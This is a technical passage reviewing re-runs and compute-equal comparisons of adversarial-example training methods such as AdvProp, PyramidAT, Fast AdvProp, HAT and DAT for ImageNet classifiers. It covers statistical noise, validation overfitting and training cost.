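Mei and colleagues are the closest to the original team, since two of them, Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille, also developed AdvProp. The team needed to re-implement AdvProp as a baseline for their own version, which uses less compute. The paper by Herrmann and colleagues shares no authors with the AdvProp paper, though both teams included Google researchers.

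The three comparisons with five attack steps give an average gain of 0.62 points. If we treat them as independent measurements, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 1.1 points. The interval is wide because there are only three comparisons, and they all use the same 50,000 validation images.

The single-step result suggests that the attack in the original experiment was too strong for ResNet-50's clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 had also done best with one step. But the weaker attack helped less on altered images. In the runs by Mei and colleagues, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 36.3% with ordinary training, 39.5% with one attack step and 42.3% with five.

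The improvement on corrupted images is the most consistent result. Herrmann and colleagues cut the mean corruption error from 74.90 to 66.88, and Mei and colleagues report a fall from 58.5 to 52.0. Both are relative reductions of 11%, the same as in the original work on EfficientNet-B7. Mei and colleagues' scores are lower for the same architecture, probably because they averaged the error rates without dividing by AlexNet's, but this should matter little for the relative reduction.

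Alibaba's re-run, the most independent one, was less successful. The company's EasyRobust library, released in 2022, includes training code for AdvProp and many other methods. The table compares the library's AdvProp network with a second set of AdvProp weights, which the library labels "Non-Official", and with the ordinary ResNet-50 from the widely used torchvision package.

| Test set | torchvision, ordinary | AdvProp, trained by Alibaba | AdvProp, "Non-Official" |
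|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 76.1% | 76.64% | 77.04% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 64.35% | 65.27% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 76.7 | 77.64 | 70.81 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 37.43% | 40.13% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 24.71% | 25.95% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.4% | 7.33% | 10.01% |

Alibaba's own network was about half a point better than torchvision's on clean images, but slightly worse on corrupted images and no better on restyled ones. The "Non-Official" weights show the same pattern that the other teams found. The half-point difference can't be attributed to AdvProp alone, because the torchvision network was trained with a different script.

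I think the poor result comes more from Alibaba's implementation or settings than from its tests, since the other AdvProp weights scored well on the same tests. Alibaba also retrained ResNet-50 with six other methods for which official weights exist. Five of the retrained networks had a corruption error within 1.6 points of the official network's, and the sixth had one 3.4 points higher. For AdvProp, the gap to the "Non-Official" weights was 6.8 points. AdvProp may be easier to get wrong than an augmentation that only changes the images, because it needs an attack and a second set of batch norm layers.

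*Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) lists another AdvProp ResNet-50, with 77.4% accuracy, which is close to the other results. That accuracy alone can't establish a gain, because the ordinary ResNet-50s in these comparisons range from 76.1% to 76.7%, a spread about as large as AdvProp's effect. A fair test requires training the AdvProp and ordinary networks with the same recipe.

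### PyramidAT on vision transformers

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal worked at DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google Research, but their paper shares no authors with the PyramidAT paper. They trained ViT-B/16, the architecture of the original experiments, with a much stronger ordinary recipe that included RandAugment, CutMix, MixUp (which blends pairs of images and their labels) and a running average of the network's weights. Ordinary training reached 82.64%. With all parameters shared, PyramidAT reached 83.14%, a gain of 0.50 points, while mixed training with ordinary per-pixel perturbations lowered accuracy to 82.37%. PyramidAT therefore beat per-pixel perturbations again, but its gain over ordinary training was smaller than in the original experiments.

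The re-run by Chiang and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and Meta, is the most independent. They trained a smaller network, ViT-S/16, with one to five attack steps, and kept the original scales, multipliers and clipping value. They tested two augmentation recipes, a weak one with only crops and flips and a strong one that added RandAugment and MixUp.

| Attack steps | Weak augmentation | Gain (points) | Strong augmentation | Gain (points) |
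|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.90% | | 79.84% | |
| 1 | 73.52% | +0.62 | 79.46% | −0.38 |
| 2 | 73.95% | +1.05 | 79.87% | +0.03 |
| 3 | 74.68% | +1.78 | 80.19% | +0.35 |
| 4 | 74.80% | +1.90 | 80.04% | +0.22 |
| 5 | 74.18% | +1.28 | 80.10% | +0.26 |

With weak augmentation, the gain was about as large as in the original work, but most of it disappeared with strong augmentation. The original experiments used five steps, so the direct comparisons are the five-step gains of 1.28 points with weak augmentation and 0.26 with strong. The best results, 1.90 and 0.35, are slightly optimistic because each is the highest of five scores on the validation images.

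Neither re-run matches the original in every detail. Chiang and colleagues don't mention random targets or matched dropout, both of which Herrmann and colleagues considered important. Rebuffi and colleagues don't give separate attack settings for their PyramidAT run. If they used their default of two attack steps, they may have understated the gain, since two steps did worse than three or more in the experiments on ViT-S/16. Both teams were also proposing alternatives to PyramidAT, so they had less reason to tune it than its developers did.

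The gains on harder images were more consistent across teams than the gain on clean ones. The table gives the change from ordinary training, using five attack steps and strong augmentation for ViT-S/16. The teams define corruption scores differently, so the last row gives the relative change in error.

| Test set | Original, ViT-B/16 | Rebuffi and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Chiang and colleagues, ViT-S/16 |
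|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | +1.79 | +0.50 | +0.26 |
| ImageNet-A | +5.51 | +4.69 | +2.52 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.42 | +3.84 | +4.98 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +7.69 | +4.17 | +2.72 |
| Corruption error, relative change | −14% | −7% | −8% |

On ViT-S/16, the gain in clean accuracy fell to about a seventh of the original figure, while the gain on renditions was still more than half of its original figure. The evidence for PyramidAT is therefore better for classifying drawings or noisy photographs than for improving accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

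### Whether the gain shrinks as the baseline improves

These results suggest that adversarial examples improve accuracy less when the ordinary training recipe is better. The fairest test compares recipes on the same architecture. For the EfficientNets, the weaker recipe is standard augmentation and the stronger one adds AutoAugment, both with an attack radius of 4.

| Method and network | Weaker recipe: baseline | Gain (points) | Stronger recipe: baseline | Gain (points) |
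|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidAT, ViT-Ti/16 | 63.58% | +1.91 | 64.27% | +1.34 |
| PyramidAT, ViT-S/16 | 72.90% | +1.28 | 79.84% | +0.26 |
| PyramidAT, ViT-B/16 | 79.92% | +1.79 | 82.64% | +0.50 |
| AdvProp, EfficientNet-B3 | 81.0% | +0.4 | 81.7% | +0.1 |
| AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | +0.9 | 84.5% | +0.7 |

The gain shrank in all five pairs. Xie and colleagues tested eight EfficientNet sizes in all. AdvProp added less accuracy on top of AutoAugment than on top of standard augmentation for seven of them, and the same amount for B4.

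Baseline accuracy alone doesn't predict the gain well, though. PyramidAT added only 0.26 points to a ViT-S/16 that reached 79.84% with ordinary training, but 1.79 points to a ViT-B/16 that reached 79.92%. The smaller network was probably already closer to the best accuracy its architecture could achieve. The ViT-B/16 had considerable room for improvement, since Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same architecture to 82.64% without adversarial examples, 0.93 points more than the original PyramidAT network achieved with them.

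Network size probably doesn't explain the small gain on ViT-S/16. PyramidAT added at least 1.34 points to the even smaller ViT-Ti/16, and up to 1.90 points to ViT-S/16 itself under the weak recipe.

The two ViT-B/16 experiments are harder to compare because the teams differed in more than augmentation. Parameter sharing seems to matter in particular. When Rebuffi and colleagues combined the pyramid attack with separate classification tokens for clean and adversarial images, accuracy rose to 83.62%, a gain of 0.98 points over ordinary training. They tested a blend of the two tokens, chosen for its average score over several test sets, so the 83.62% isn't a pure measure of clean accuracy. Still, a gain of about one point is evidently possible with a strong training recipe. I think gains do shrink as recipes get stronger, but these results don't support extrapolating that trend to zero.

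### Chance and repeated runs

Many of these gains are small enough that chance matters. For a network with accuracy p on n test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0016$$

or 0.16 points at 85% accuracy. If two such networks made their errors independently, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, about 0.23 points. A gain of 0.3 points would then be unremarkable.

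In practice, networks tend to get the same easy images right and the same hard ones wrong. Those images cancel out of the comparison, and only the images on which exactly one network is correct affect the difference. Let b be the share that only the first network gets right and c the share that only the second gets right. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

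If two networks with 85% accuracy made errors independently, exactly one of them would be right on 25.5% of the images, which gives the standard error of 0.23 points above. If that share were only 8%, the standard error would be about 0.13 points. The 8% is an illustration, because the actual share can't be calculated from accuracy scores alone, though anyone with both sets of weights could measure it in an afternoon.

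This calculation covers only the choice of test images. It takes the two trained networks as given, whereas a claim about a training method also has to hold when someone trains the networks again. With one run per method, the variance of a single run enters the comparison twice:

$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{\text{(test-image error)}^2 + 2 \times \text{(run-to-run deviation)}^2}$$

The three ResNet-152 runs in the feature-denoising work had a standard deviation of about 0.05 points. Combined with a test-image error of 0.13 points, this gives a total error of 0.15 points for a single comparison. If the deviation were 0.1 points, the total would be 0.19. These totals are slightly too high, because some of the variation between runs on a fixed test set is itself test-image error. As a rough rule, a gain in a single comparison is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least 0.3 to 0.4 points.

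By that standard, the original PyramidAT result is secure and the 0.50-point gain that Rebuffi and colleagues found is probably real. The 0.26-point gain on ViT-S/16 with strong augmentation could be noise. The best result in that series, 0.35 points, is borderline even before allowing for the fact that it was the best of five runs. The runs with three, four and five steps all beat the baseline, which is somewhat better evidence than any one of them alone. However, they share a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would have inflated all three gains.

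Repeated runs would settle much of this, but few have been reported. Xie and colleagues, Rebuffi and colleagues and Chiang and colleagues all give one ImageNet accuracy per setting, with no spread across random seeds, as do Herrmann and colleagues and Mei and colleagues for their main results. The experiments that did average several runs, such as the ten-run averages for split batch norm by Merchant and colleagues, used CIFAR-10, where training takes far less compute. The variation across the three ResNet-152 runs therefore has to serve as the estimate for transformers and EfficientNets, which may vary more.

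### Settings chosen on the validation images

Xie and colleagues chose AdvProp's attack radius using the validation images. A method with several such settings has more chances to overfit those 50,000 images than ordinary training does. ImageNet-V2 can test for this overfitting because its images are new. ImageNet-ReaL relabels the validation images, so it can show only whether a gain depends on errors in the original labels.

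| Comparison | Validation (points) | ReaL (points) | V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp, ResNet-50, Herrmann and colleagues | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.28 |
| PyramidAT, ResNet-50, Herrmann and colleagues | +0.78 | +1.11 | +1.65 |
| PyramidAT, MLP-Mixer, Herrmann and colleagues | +1.02 | +1.14 | +1.59 |
| PyramidAT, Discrete ViT, Herrmann and colleagues | +0.55 | +0.69 | +0.91 |
| PyramidAT, ViT-B/16, Herrmann and colleagues | +1.79 | +1.68 | +3.33 |
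| PyramidAT, ViT-B/16, Rebuffi and colleagues | +0.50 | +0.49 | +1.11 |

All six gains were larger on ImageNet-V2 than on the validation set. This is partly because ImageNet-V2 is harder and leaves more errors to correct, but the relative reduction in error was also larger in every case except MLP-Mixer, where it was about the same. In the run by Rebuffi and colleagues, PyramidAT removed 2.9% of the errors on the validation set and 3.9% on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 has only 10,000 images, so the result for any single pair of networks is noisy, and the six comparisons are not independent because they use the same images. Still, the results show no sign that the gains came from tuning to the validation set.

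Chiang and colleagues had the same concern because they had no separate validation set, so they also tested on ImageNet-V2. Their check is less useful here because it covers only their own shared-pattern variant, not their re-run of PyramidAT. The gains ranged from 0.10 to 0.43 points, which could be due to chance on a test set of 10,000 images.

Chiang and colleagues' ImageNet-V2 scores are also puzzling. Their ordinary ViT-S/16 reached 79.81%, almost the same as its 79.84% on the validation set. In the experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, a ViT-B/16 with 79.92% on the validation set reached only 67.49% on ImageNet-V2. The dataset comes in three versions, which differ in how readily human annotators matched the images to their labels, and networks score much higher on the easier versions. Chiang and colleagues don't say which they used. An easier version is the most likely explanation,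 although an evaluation error could also produce such scores. Either way, their figures aren't comparable with the ImageNet-V2 results in the table.

Xie and colleagues did not test their AdvProp-trained EfficientNets on ImageNet-V2. Results on their other test sets show that the networks improved on unusual images, but not how much of B7's 0.7-point gain would carry over to new, ordinary photographs.

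### Code and trained networks

Xie and colleagues released their trained EfficientNets through Google's public code repository, and Mei and colleagues published code for their faster version of AdvProp. Herrmann and colleagues' project page links to code for PyramidAT but doesn't mention trained weights. Neither Rebuffi and colleagues nor Chiang and colleagues link to code or weights for their re-runs, so their smaller gains are hard to investigate further. Alibaba released the most complete record, with weights, training settings and logs for its AdvProp network, so other researchers could look for the cause of its poor result on corrupted images.

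The re-runs of AdvProp described here compared matching networks trained with and without it only for ResNets. The evidence for the 0.7-point gain on EfficientNet-B7, the result that made the method known, still comes from the original team's experiments. Anyone can check a finished network's accuracy using released weights, but showing that AdvProp caused the gain requires training a matching network without it.

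## Comparisons at equal training cost

Most of the gains from adversarial examples described so far were measured against a network trained with a fraction of the computation. Mei and colleagues concede that this makes comparisons with augmentation methods that need little computation look unfair. They also compare AdvProp with ordinary training using the same amount of computation for both.

### The cost of the attack

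Take one forward and backward pass through the network, for one image, as the unit of cost. Ordinary training on N images then costs N per epoch. With a K-step attack, AdvProp and PyramidAT need K passes to build each adversarial image, one to train on it and one to train on the clean original:

$$\text{cost} = N + KN + N = (K+2)N$$

Training with the usual five-step attack takes seven times as much computation as standard training, and five-sevenths of that computation goes into building the adversarial images. A one-step attack takes three times as much computation as standard training.

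The formula slightly overstates the cost in principle, because an attack pass needs gradients only for the pixels and not for every weight. The saving is small in practice. Chiang and colleagues timed PyramidAT on ViT-S/16, using eight A100 GPUs and 300 epochs per run:

| Attack steps | Cost by the formula | Training time (hours) | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1× | 12.7 | 1× |
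| 1 | 3× | 36.5 | 2.9× |
| 2 | 4× | 49.3 | 3.9× |
| 3 | 5× | 61.8 | 4.9× |
| 4 | 6× | 75.4 | 5.9× |
| 5 | 7× | 88.9 | 7.0× |

### AdvProp on an ordinary budget

Mei and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for 105 epochs. To give AdvProp the same total compute, they divided its epochs by its compute per epoch relative to ordinary training, which left 15 epochs for the five-step attack and 35 for the one-step attack.

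| Training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105 | 76.2% | 58.5 | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| AdvProp, five steps | 15 | 66.8% | 66.2 | 31.7% | 8.6% |
| AdvProp, one step | 35 | 73.9% | 59.6 | 36.5% | 9.3% |

With five steps, AdvProp lost 9.4 points of clean accuracy. Larger networks lost almost the same amount, 9.2 points on ResNet-101 and 9.3 on ResNet-152. The gains on corrupted images also disappeared. Accuracy improved only on Stylized-ImageNet, where the 15-epoch versions of ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 beat every other equal-budget version of those networks. Mei and colleagues suspect that the larger share of adversarial images pushed the networks towards relying on shape.

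This is a harsh test because the 15-epoch network gets about a seventh as many weight updates as the ordinary one and sees each clean photograph 15 times instead of 105. A method that mainly prevents overfitting does little for a network that has barely had time to fit its training images. The comparison includes no ordinary network trained for 15 epochs, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the short schedule and how much, if any, came from the adversarial images. It does rule out AdvProp in its original form for anyone with only enough computation for one ordinary training run. For someone with seven times that much, the choice depends on what else the extra computation could achieve.

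### Fast AdvProp

Mei and colleagues designed Fast AdvProp to fit within the ordinary budget. Each training step works as follows:

1. Split the batch. Four-fifths of the images stay clean, and the remaining fifth are for the attack. The attacked images have no clean copies in the batch.
2. Add random noise of up to 1 to every pixel value of the attacked fifth. Pass these noisy images through the network and compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights.
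3. Move each pixel value by 1 in the direction that raises the loss, then clip the total change to a radius of 1.
4. Train on the resulting adversarial images with the auxiliary batch norm layers, and on the clean images with the main ones.
5. Add up the weight gradients from the clean, noisy and adversarial images, with the last two at half weight, and update the network.

If p is the share of images attacked, an epoch costs

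$$(1-p)N + p(K+1)N = (1+pK)N$$

which is 1.2N for p = 0.2 and one attack step. Cutting the schedule from 105 epochs to 87 brings the total back to that of ordinary training.

The second step saves computation by using one pass to update both the pixels and the weights. The pixels move to raise the loss and the weights move to lower it, so the noisy images serve as extra training examples. The attack has to be untargeted because a random-target attack computes the loss for a wrong label, and reusing its weight gradient would teach the network that label.

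An attack normally runs the network in test mode, where batch norm uses running averages, but combining this with reused gradients made training fail numerically. Mei and colleagues therefore let the attack use the current batch's statistics. This leaked information, because batch norm lets images in the same batch influence one another, and the same group of images now passed through the network twice. The network reached 88.0% accuracy on adversarial training images and only 73.3% on clean ones, although the adversarial images should have been harder. They fixed this by shuffling the adversarial images between GPUs, so that each GPU normalized a different group the second time. This raised validation accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%.

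Mei and colleagues made two further corrections. An attacked image passes through the network twice, so the first correction gives each pass half the weight of a clean image. The auxiliary layers learn from only a fifth of the images, which makes their gradients much smaller than those of the shared layers, so the second rescales the gradients to keep all layers learning at a similar speed. With neither correction, accuracy was 76.20%, the same as ordinary training. Correcting only the image weights gave 76.27%, correcting only the learning speeds gave 76.35%, and both together gave 76.53%. Each individual gain is small enough to be due to chance.

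Attacking more images lowered accuracy at this fixed budget, because attacks take time that could go to more epochs. Accuracy was 76.5% with 11% or 20% of images attacked, 76.0% with a third and 75.4% with half.

On three ResNets, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow and Fast AdvProp on the right, the results were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
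|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% → 76.5% | 58.5 → 56.4 | 36.3% → 38.2% | 7.8% → 8.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.8% → 77.8% | 54.7 → 51.7 | 40.1% → 41.0% | 9.1% → 10.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% → 78.6% | 52.3 → 49.8 | 40.5% → 42.0% | 10.5% → 12.4% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that Fast AdvProp scales better with larger networks, but its gains in clean accuracy (0.3, 0 and 0.3 points) do not increase with network size. A single gain of 0.3 points is also about as large as chance alone could produce. The improvements on harder images are more convincing, since Fast AdvProp does better in all nine comparisons.

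Fast AdvProp improved robustness but not clean accuracy when the baseline already used a stronger augmentation, either Mixup or CutMix. Mei and colleagues applied these augmentations only to the clean images and describe the resulting ImageNet accuracy as comparable to the baseline's, without giving figures. With CutMix, adding Fast AdvProp reduced the corruption error from 58.9 to 55.0 and raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 1.3 points. With Mixup, it reduced the error from 53.4 to 52.2 and raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 0.7 points.

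With equal training compute, adversarial examples have produced a small and uncertain accuracy gain on ordinary photographs and a fairly reliable one on altered images. Most of AdvProp's gain on ordinary photographs with ResNet-50 depended on the extra compute. The one-step version reached 77.5% when every image was attacked, which took three times the compute of ordinary training. Attacking only a fifth of the images lowered accuracy to 76.6%, even with the full 105 epochs.

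### One perturbation for the whole dataset

Chiang and colleagues reduced the cost of PyramidAT by replacing the separate attack on each image with the shared pattern δ described earlier. The objective of this method, universal pyramid training, is:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In PyramidAT, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can tailor δ to each image. Here the maximum is outside, so the attacker must find one pattern that raises the average loss over all training images. A pattern that reddens the top left corner, for example, reddens it in every image. A shared pattern can never raise the average loss by more than the best individual perturbations would.

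The pattern starts at zero and changes slowly throughout training. For each batch, the network computes the loss on the clean images and on the same images with the pattern added. One backward pass gives the gradients for updating the weights to lower the loss and the pattern to raise it. The attack therefore needs no extra passes, and the only added computation comes from training on twice as many images.

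Training with the shared pattern took 26.6 hours, 70% less than the 88.9 hours for five-step PyramidAT but about twice the 12.7 hours for ordinary training. With strong augmentation, the shared pattern raised ViT-S/16's clean accuracy by 0.44 points, more than PyramidAT did at any number of steps tested. That gain came from the best of six radii, chosen without a separate validation set. The other five radii gave gains of 0.05 to 0.39 points, and the average across all six was 0.28. Since all six runs beat the baseline, a small real gain is likely, although they were all compared with the same baseline run.

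The shared pattern needs less compute than five-step PyramidAT but improves accuracy less on unusual images. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 33.65% after ordinary training, 35.45% with the shared pattern and 38.63% with PyramidAT. On Stylized-ImageNet, the shared pattern gained 0.68 points and PyramidAT gained 4.15. Increasing the shared pattern's radius to 12 narrowed both gaps but reduced its gain on clean images to 0.20 points.

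Universal pyramid training has not been strictly tested at equal training time. Chiang and colleagues compare it with PyramidAT, which takes longer, and with ordinary training that takes half as long, but not with an ordinary network trained for the same 26.6 hours.

### Whether one attack step is enough

A one-step attack is the simplest way to save computation, but evidence conflicts on how well it works. Mei and colleagues found that one step worked better than five on ResNet-50, while Rebuffi and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 did worse with a one-step attack than with ordinary training, even with separate classification tokens. The table also includes two EfficientNets from the original AdvProp experiments by Xie and colleagues.

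| Network and method | Radius of the one-step attack | Ordinary training | One step | Best with two to five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, AdvProp | 1 | 76.2% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdvProp | 1 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp | 1 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B/16, two tokens | 4 | 82.64% | 81.31% | 83.60% |
| ViT-S/16, PyramidAT, weak augmentation | 6, times the multipliers | 72.90% | 73.52% | 74.80% |
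| ViT-S/16, PyramidAT, strong augmentation | 6, times the multipliers | 79.84% | 79.46% | 80.19% |

The 81.31% for ViT-B/16 came from training with the better of two one-step attacks, and the other gave 81.00%. Both networks ended with no robustness, even in their adversarial mode. This fits the earlier explanation that the network learned to defeat the one-step attack, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

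The radius could explain the conflict. Within a radius of 1, the loss has little room to curve, so a single step should land close to the worst permitted image, leaving the network less of a difference to exploit. At a radius of 4 or more, one large step can land far from the worst image. But every experiment at radius 1 in the table used a convolutional network, and every experiment at a larger radius used a transformer, so the architecture or the training recipe could also be responsible. Training ViT-B/16 with one step at radius 1 would help separate these explanations.

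The usual five attack steps look wasteful on both models. On EfficientNet-B7, a one-step attack achieved 0.5 points of the 0.7-point gain from five steps, with three-sevenths of the training compute. On ViT-B/16, two steps reached 83.56% accuracy with four times the compute of ordinary training, while five steps reached 83.60% with seven times.

### Other uses of the same computation

For small ResNets, training a larger network improves clean accuracy more than spending the same computation on AdvProp. ResNet-152 needs about three times as much computation per image as ResNet-50, so training it normally takes about as much computation as training ResNet-50 with one-step AdvProp. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, the normally trained ResNet-152 reached 78.3% accuracy and the AdvProp ResNet-50 reached 77.5%. A normally trained ResNet-101 reached 77.8% with about twice the computation of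 ordinary training of ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 with five-step AdvProp reached 77.0% with seven times the computation.

On altered images, however, adversarial training helped ResNet-50 more than tripling its number of layers did. ResNet-50 with five-step AdvProp scored 42.3% on ImageNet-R and 12.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, while the ordinary ResNet-152 scored 40.5% and 10.5%. Their corruption errors were almost equal, at 52.0 and 52.3. The ResNet-152 took less than half as much compute to train.

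Enlarging a network improves accuracy less when the network is already large, which makes AdvProp more competitive. The next table estimates the training computation for the largest EfficientNets relative to an ordinary B7. The estimates assume that all the networks train for the same number of epochs, that B6 needs half as much computation per image as B7, and that B8 needs 1.9 times as much, as the EfficientNet scaling rule implies.

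| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Training cost | Cost per image classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| B7, ordinary | 84.5% | 1 | 1 |
| B8, ordinary | 84.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B6, AdvProp, one step | 84.6% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B6, AdvProp, five steps | 84.8% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B7, AdvProp, one step | 85.0% | 3 | 1 |
| B7, AdvProp, five steps | 85.2% | 7 | 1 |

Going from B6 to B7 added 0.3 percentage points under ordinary training, and so did going from B7 to B8. Seven times B7's training compute would be enough to train a network about three steps larger. If each step added another 0.3 points, accuracy would reach about 85.4%, close to the 85.2% that AdvProp reached with B7. This extrapolates beyond any network in the experiments, but it suggests that at this size, using AdvProp and training a larger network improve accuracy by roughly the same amount for the same compute.

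Better training recipes improve accuracy much more per hour of training than AdvProp or PyramidAT. Chiang and colleagues raised ViT-S/16's accuracy from 72.90% to 79.84% by strengthening the augmentation, and training still took 12.7 hours. Adding five-step PyramidAT to the original recipe took 76.2 more hours and gained 1.28 points. The earlier comparisons of ViT-B/16 recipes, and of RandAugment with AdvProp on EfficientNet-B7, support the same conclusion.

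However, a developer can combine adversarial examples with a better training recipe, so it makes sense to try the improvements that need little compute first. Once the recipe is strong, the alternatives also take more compute. Rebuffi and colleagues compared their method, mixed training with two tokens, with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The pre-trained network reached 83.10% accuracy after fine-tuning, while their method reached 83.56%. They don't report how the two compare in training compute, so this isn't a comparison at equal compute.

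The remaining option is to train the same network for longer. Herrmann and colleagues state that more training time does not improve their ordinary ViT-B/16, which would mean that PyramidAT benefits from extra computation when ordinary training does not. They give no accuracies or schedule lengths to support this. The claim is plausible for a network that overfits, since more passes over the same images would only make it fit them more closely. But it covers only one training recipe, and stronger augmentation can make a longer schedule worthwhile. Mei and colleagues trained with Mixup for 180 epochs and CutMix for 210, instead of the usual 105, because these methods need more time to take full effect. A fair comparison for five-step PyramidAT would be an ordinary network trained with strong augmentation for up to seven times the usual number of epochs, but Herrmann, Rebuffi, Chiang and their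 colleagues report no such run.

Herrmann and colleagues also point out that PyramidAT doesn't change the compute needed to run the finished network, which is a good argument against comparing it with larger networks on training compute alone. In the table, the five-step AdvProp B6 has the same accuracy as the ordinary B8, but takes more compute to train and far less to run. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training an ordinary B7 for 350 epochs on 1.28 million images takes about as much as classifying 1.3 billion images with it. On these assumptions, the AdvProp B6 uses less compute overall than the B8 after each has classified about 1.5 billion images. A large photo service might classify that many, but most research projects would not. The argument doesn't apply to comparisons with better recipes or longer schedules, which don't change the compute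 needed to run the network either.

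## Variants of the method and tests on other tasks

*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compared a method similar to PyramidAT with longer ordinary training that used the same compute, and the method kept more than half of its gain. Other teams have changed the perturbation more radically, or tried adversarial examples in object detection, medical imaging and small image datasets.

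### New kinds of altered image

Bai and colleagues suspected that vision transformers make poor use of high-frequency detail. When they filtered the ImageNet validation images, ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-50 on the low frequencies but did worse on the high ones. Their method, HAT, adds perturbations from a three-step attack with a radius of 2 and minimizes

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(3\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+0.01\,L_{KL}(\theta,x+\delta,x)\big)$$

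where L_KL measures how much the network's predictions for the two versions of the image differ. Clean and adversarial images share every parameter. Instead of an adapter, HAT relies on its schedule: 200 epochs on both kinds of image, then 100 on clean images alone.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, let the attack act only through an image tokenizer. This is a pre-trained network that encodes an image as a grid of entries from a fixed list of 16,384 "visual words" and then redraws the image from them. Their method, DAT, has four steps:

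1. Redraw the training image through the tokenizer and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for the redrawn version.
2. Add 0.1 times this gradient to the original image.
3. Redraw the altered image. About 3.8% of its visual words now differ.
4. Train the classifier on the result.

DAT sets no limit on how much a pixel can change. The published algorithm trains only on the altered images, so it isn't strictly mixed training, although most of the visual words in each image stay the same.

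In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) replaced adversarial examples with training images redrawn in the texture of other training images. For example, a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon is labeled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. As in AdvProp, the altered images go through auxiliary batch norm layers.

| Method | Network | Ordinary training | With the method | Gain (points) | Equal-compute baseline |
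|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | ViT-Ti/16 | 72.2% | 73.3% | +1.1 | no |
| HAT | ViT-B/16 | 82.0% | 83.2% | +1.2 | yes |
| HAT | Swin-B | 83.5% | 84.0% | +0.5 | no |
| HAT | VOLO-D5 | 86.1% | 86.3% | +0.2 | no |
| HAT | ResNet-50 | 79.8% | 80.2% | +0.4 | no |
| DAT | ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 76.52% | +0.39 | no |
| DAT | ViT-B/16 | 79.91% | 81.46% | +1.55 | no |
| DAT | ViT-Huge, pre-trained | 86.90% | 87.02% | +0.12 | no |
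| Shape-texture | ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.9% | +0.5 | nearly |
| Shape-texture | ResNet-152 | 78.6% | 79.8% | +1.2 | nearly |

Swin and VOLO are later transformer designs. The gains on the two most accurate networks, VOLO-D5 and ViT-Huge, are small enough that they could be due to chance. DAT improved ViT-B/16 by a large margin, but it started from the same weak training recipe as PyramidAT, whereas HAT improved a ViT-B/16 that already reached 82.0% accuracy.

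HAT's success without an adapter is surprising, because a fully shared ViT-B/16 lost 0.27 points in the experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues. HAT's final 100 epochs on clean images may explain the difference. The larger radius of 4 used by Rebuffi and colleagues probably doesn't, since HAT still reached 83.1% at that radius with five attack steps.

Mao and colleagues also compared DAT with earlier methods on their ViT-B/16. Relative to ordinary training, PyramidAT gained 1.77 points, but AdvProp lost 0.37, Fast AdvProp 0.89 and shape-texture training 0.58. Mao and colleagues attribute the losses to the lack of batch norm in ViTs. That can't fully explain them, because Rebuffi and colleagues gained 0.99 points with duplicate layer norms. On ResNet-50, PyramidAT lost 0.67 points without an auxiliary batch norm, but it had gained 0.78 with one in the original experiments.

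### Longer ordinary training as the baseline

Bai and colleagues trained an ordinary ViT-B/16 for more epochs to match HAT's compute:

| Training compute | Ordinary training | HAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 82.0% (300 epochs) | |
| 1.7× | 82.5% (500 epochs) | 83.1% (two attack steps) |
| 2.3× | 82.4% (690 epochs) | 83.2% (three attack steps) |

At equal compute, the gain from three-step HAT falls from 1.2 to 0.8 points. Elsewhere the paper gives the 2.3-fold increase in compute as the figure for two attack steps, not three, but two-step HAT also beats the network trained ordinarily for 690 epochs, by 0.7 points. Ordinary training had stopped improving by 500 epochs, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap. This is stronger evidence for a gain in clean accuracy than any of the equal-compute results for AdvProp, and it comes from a network with strong ordinary augmentation.

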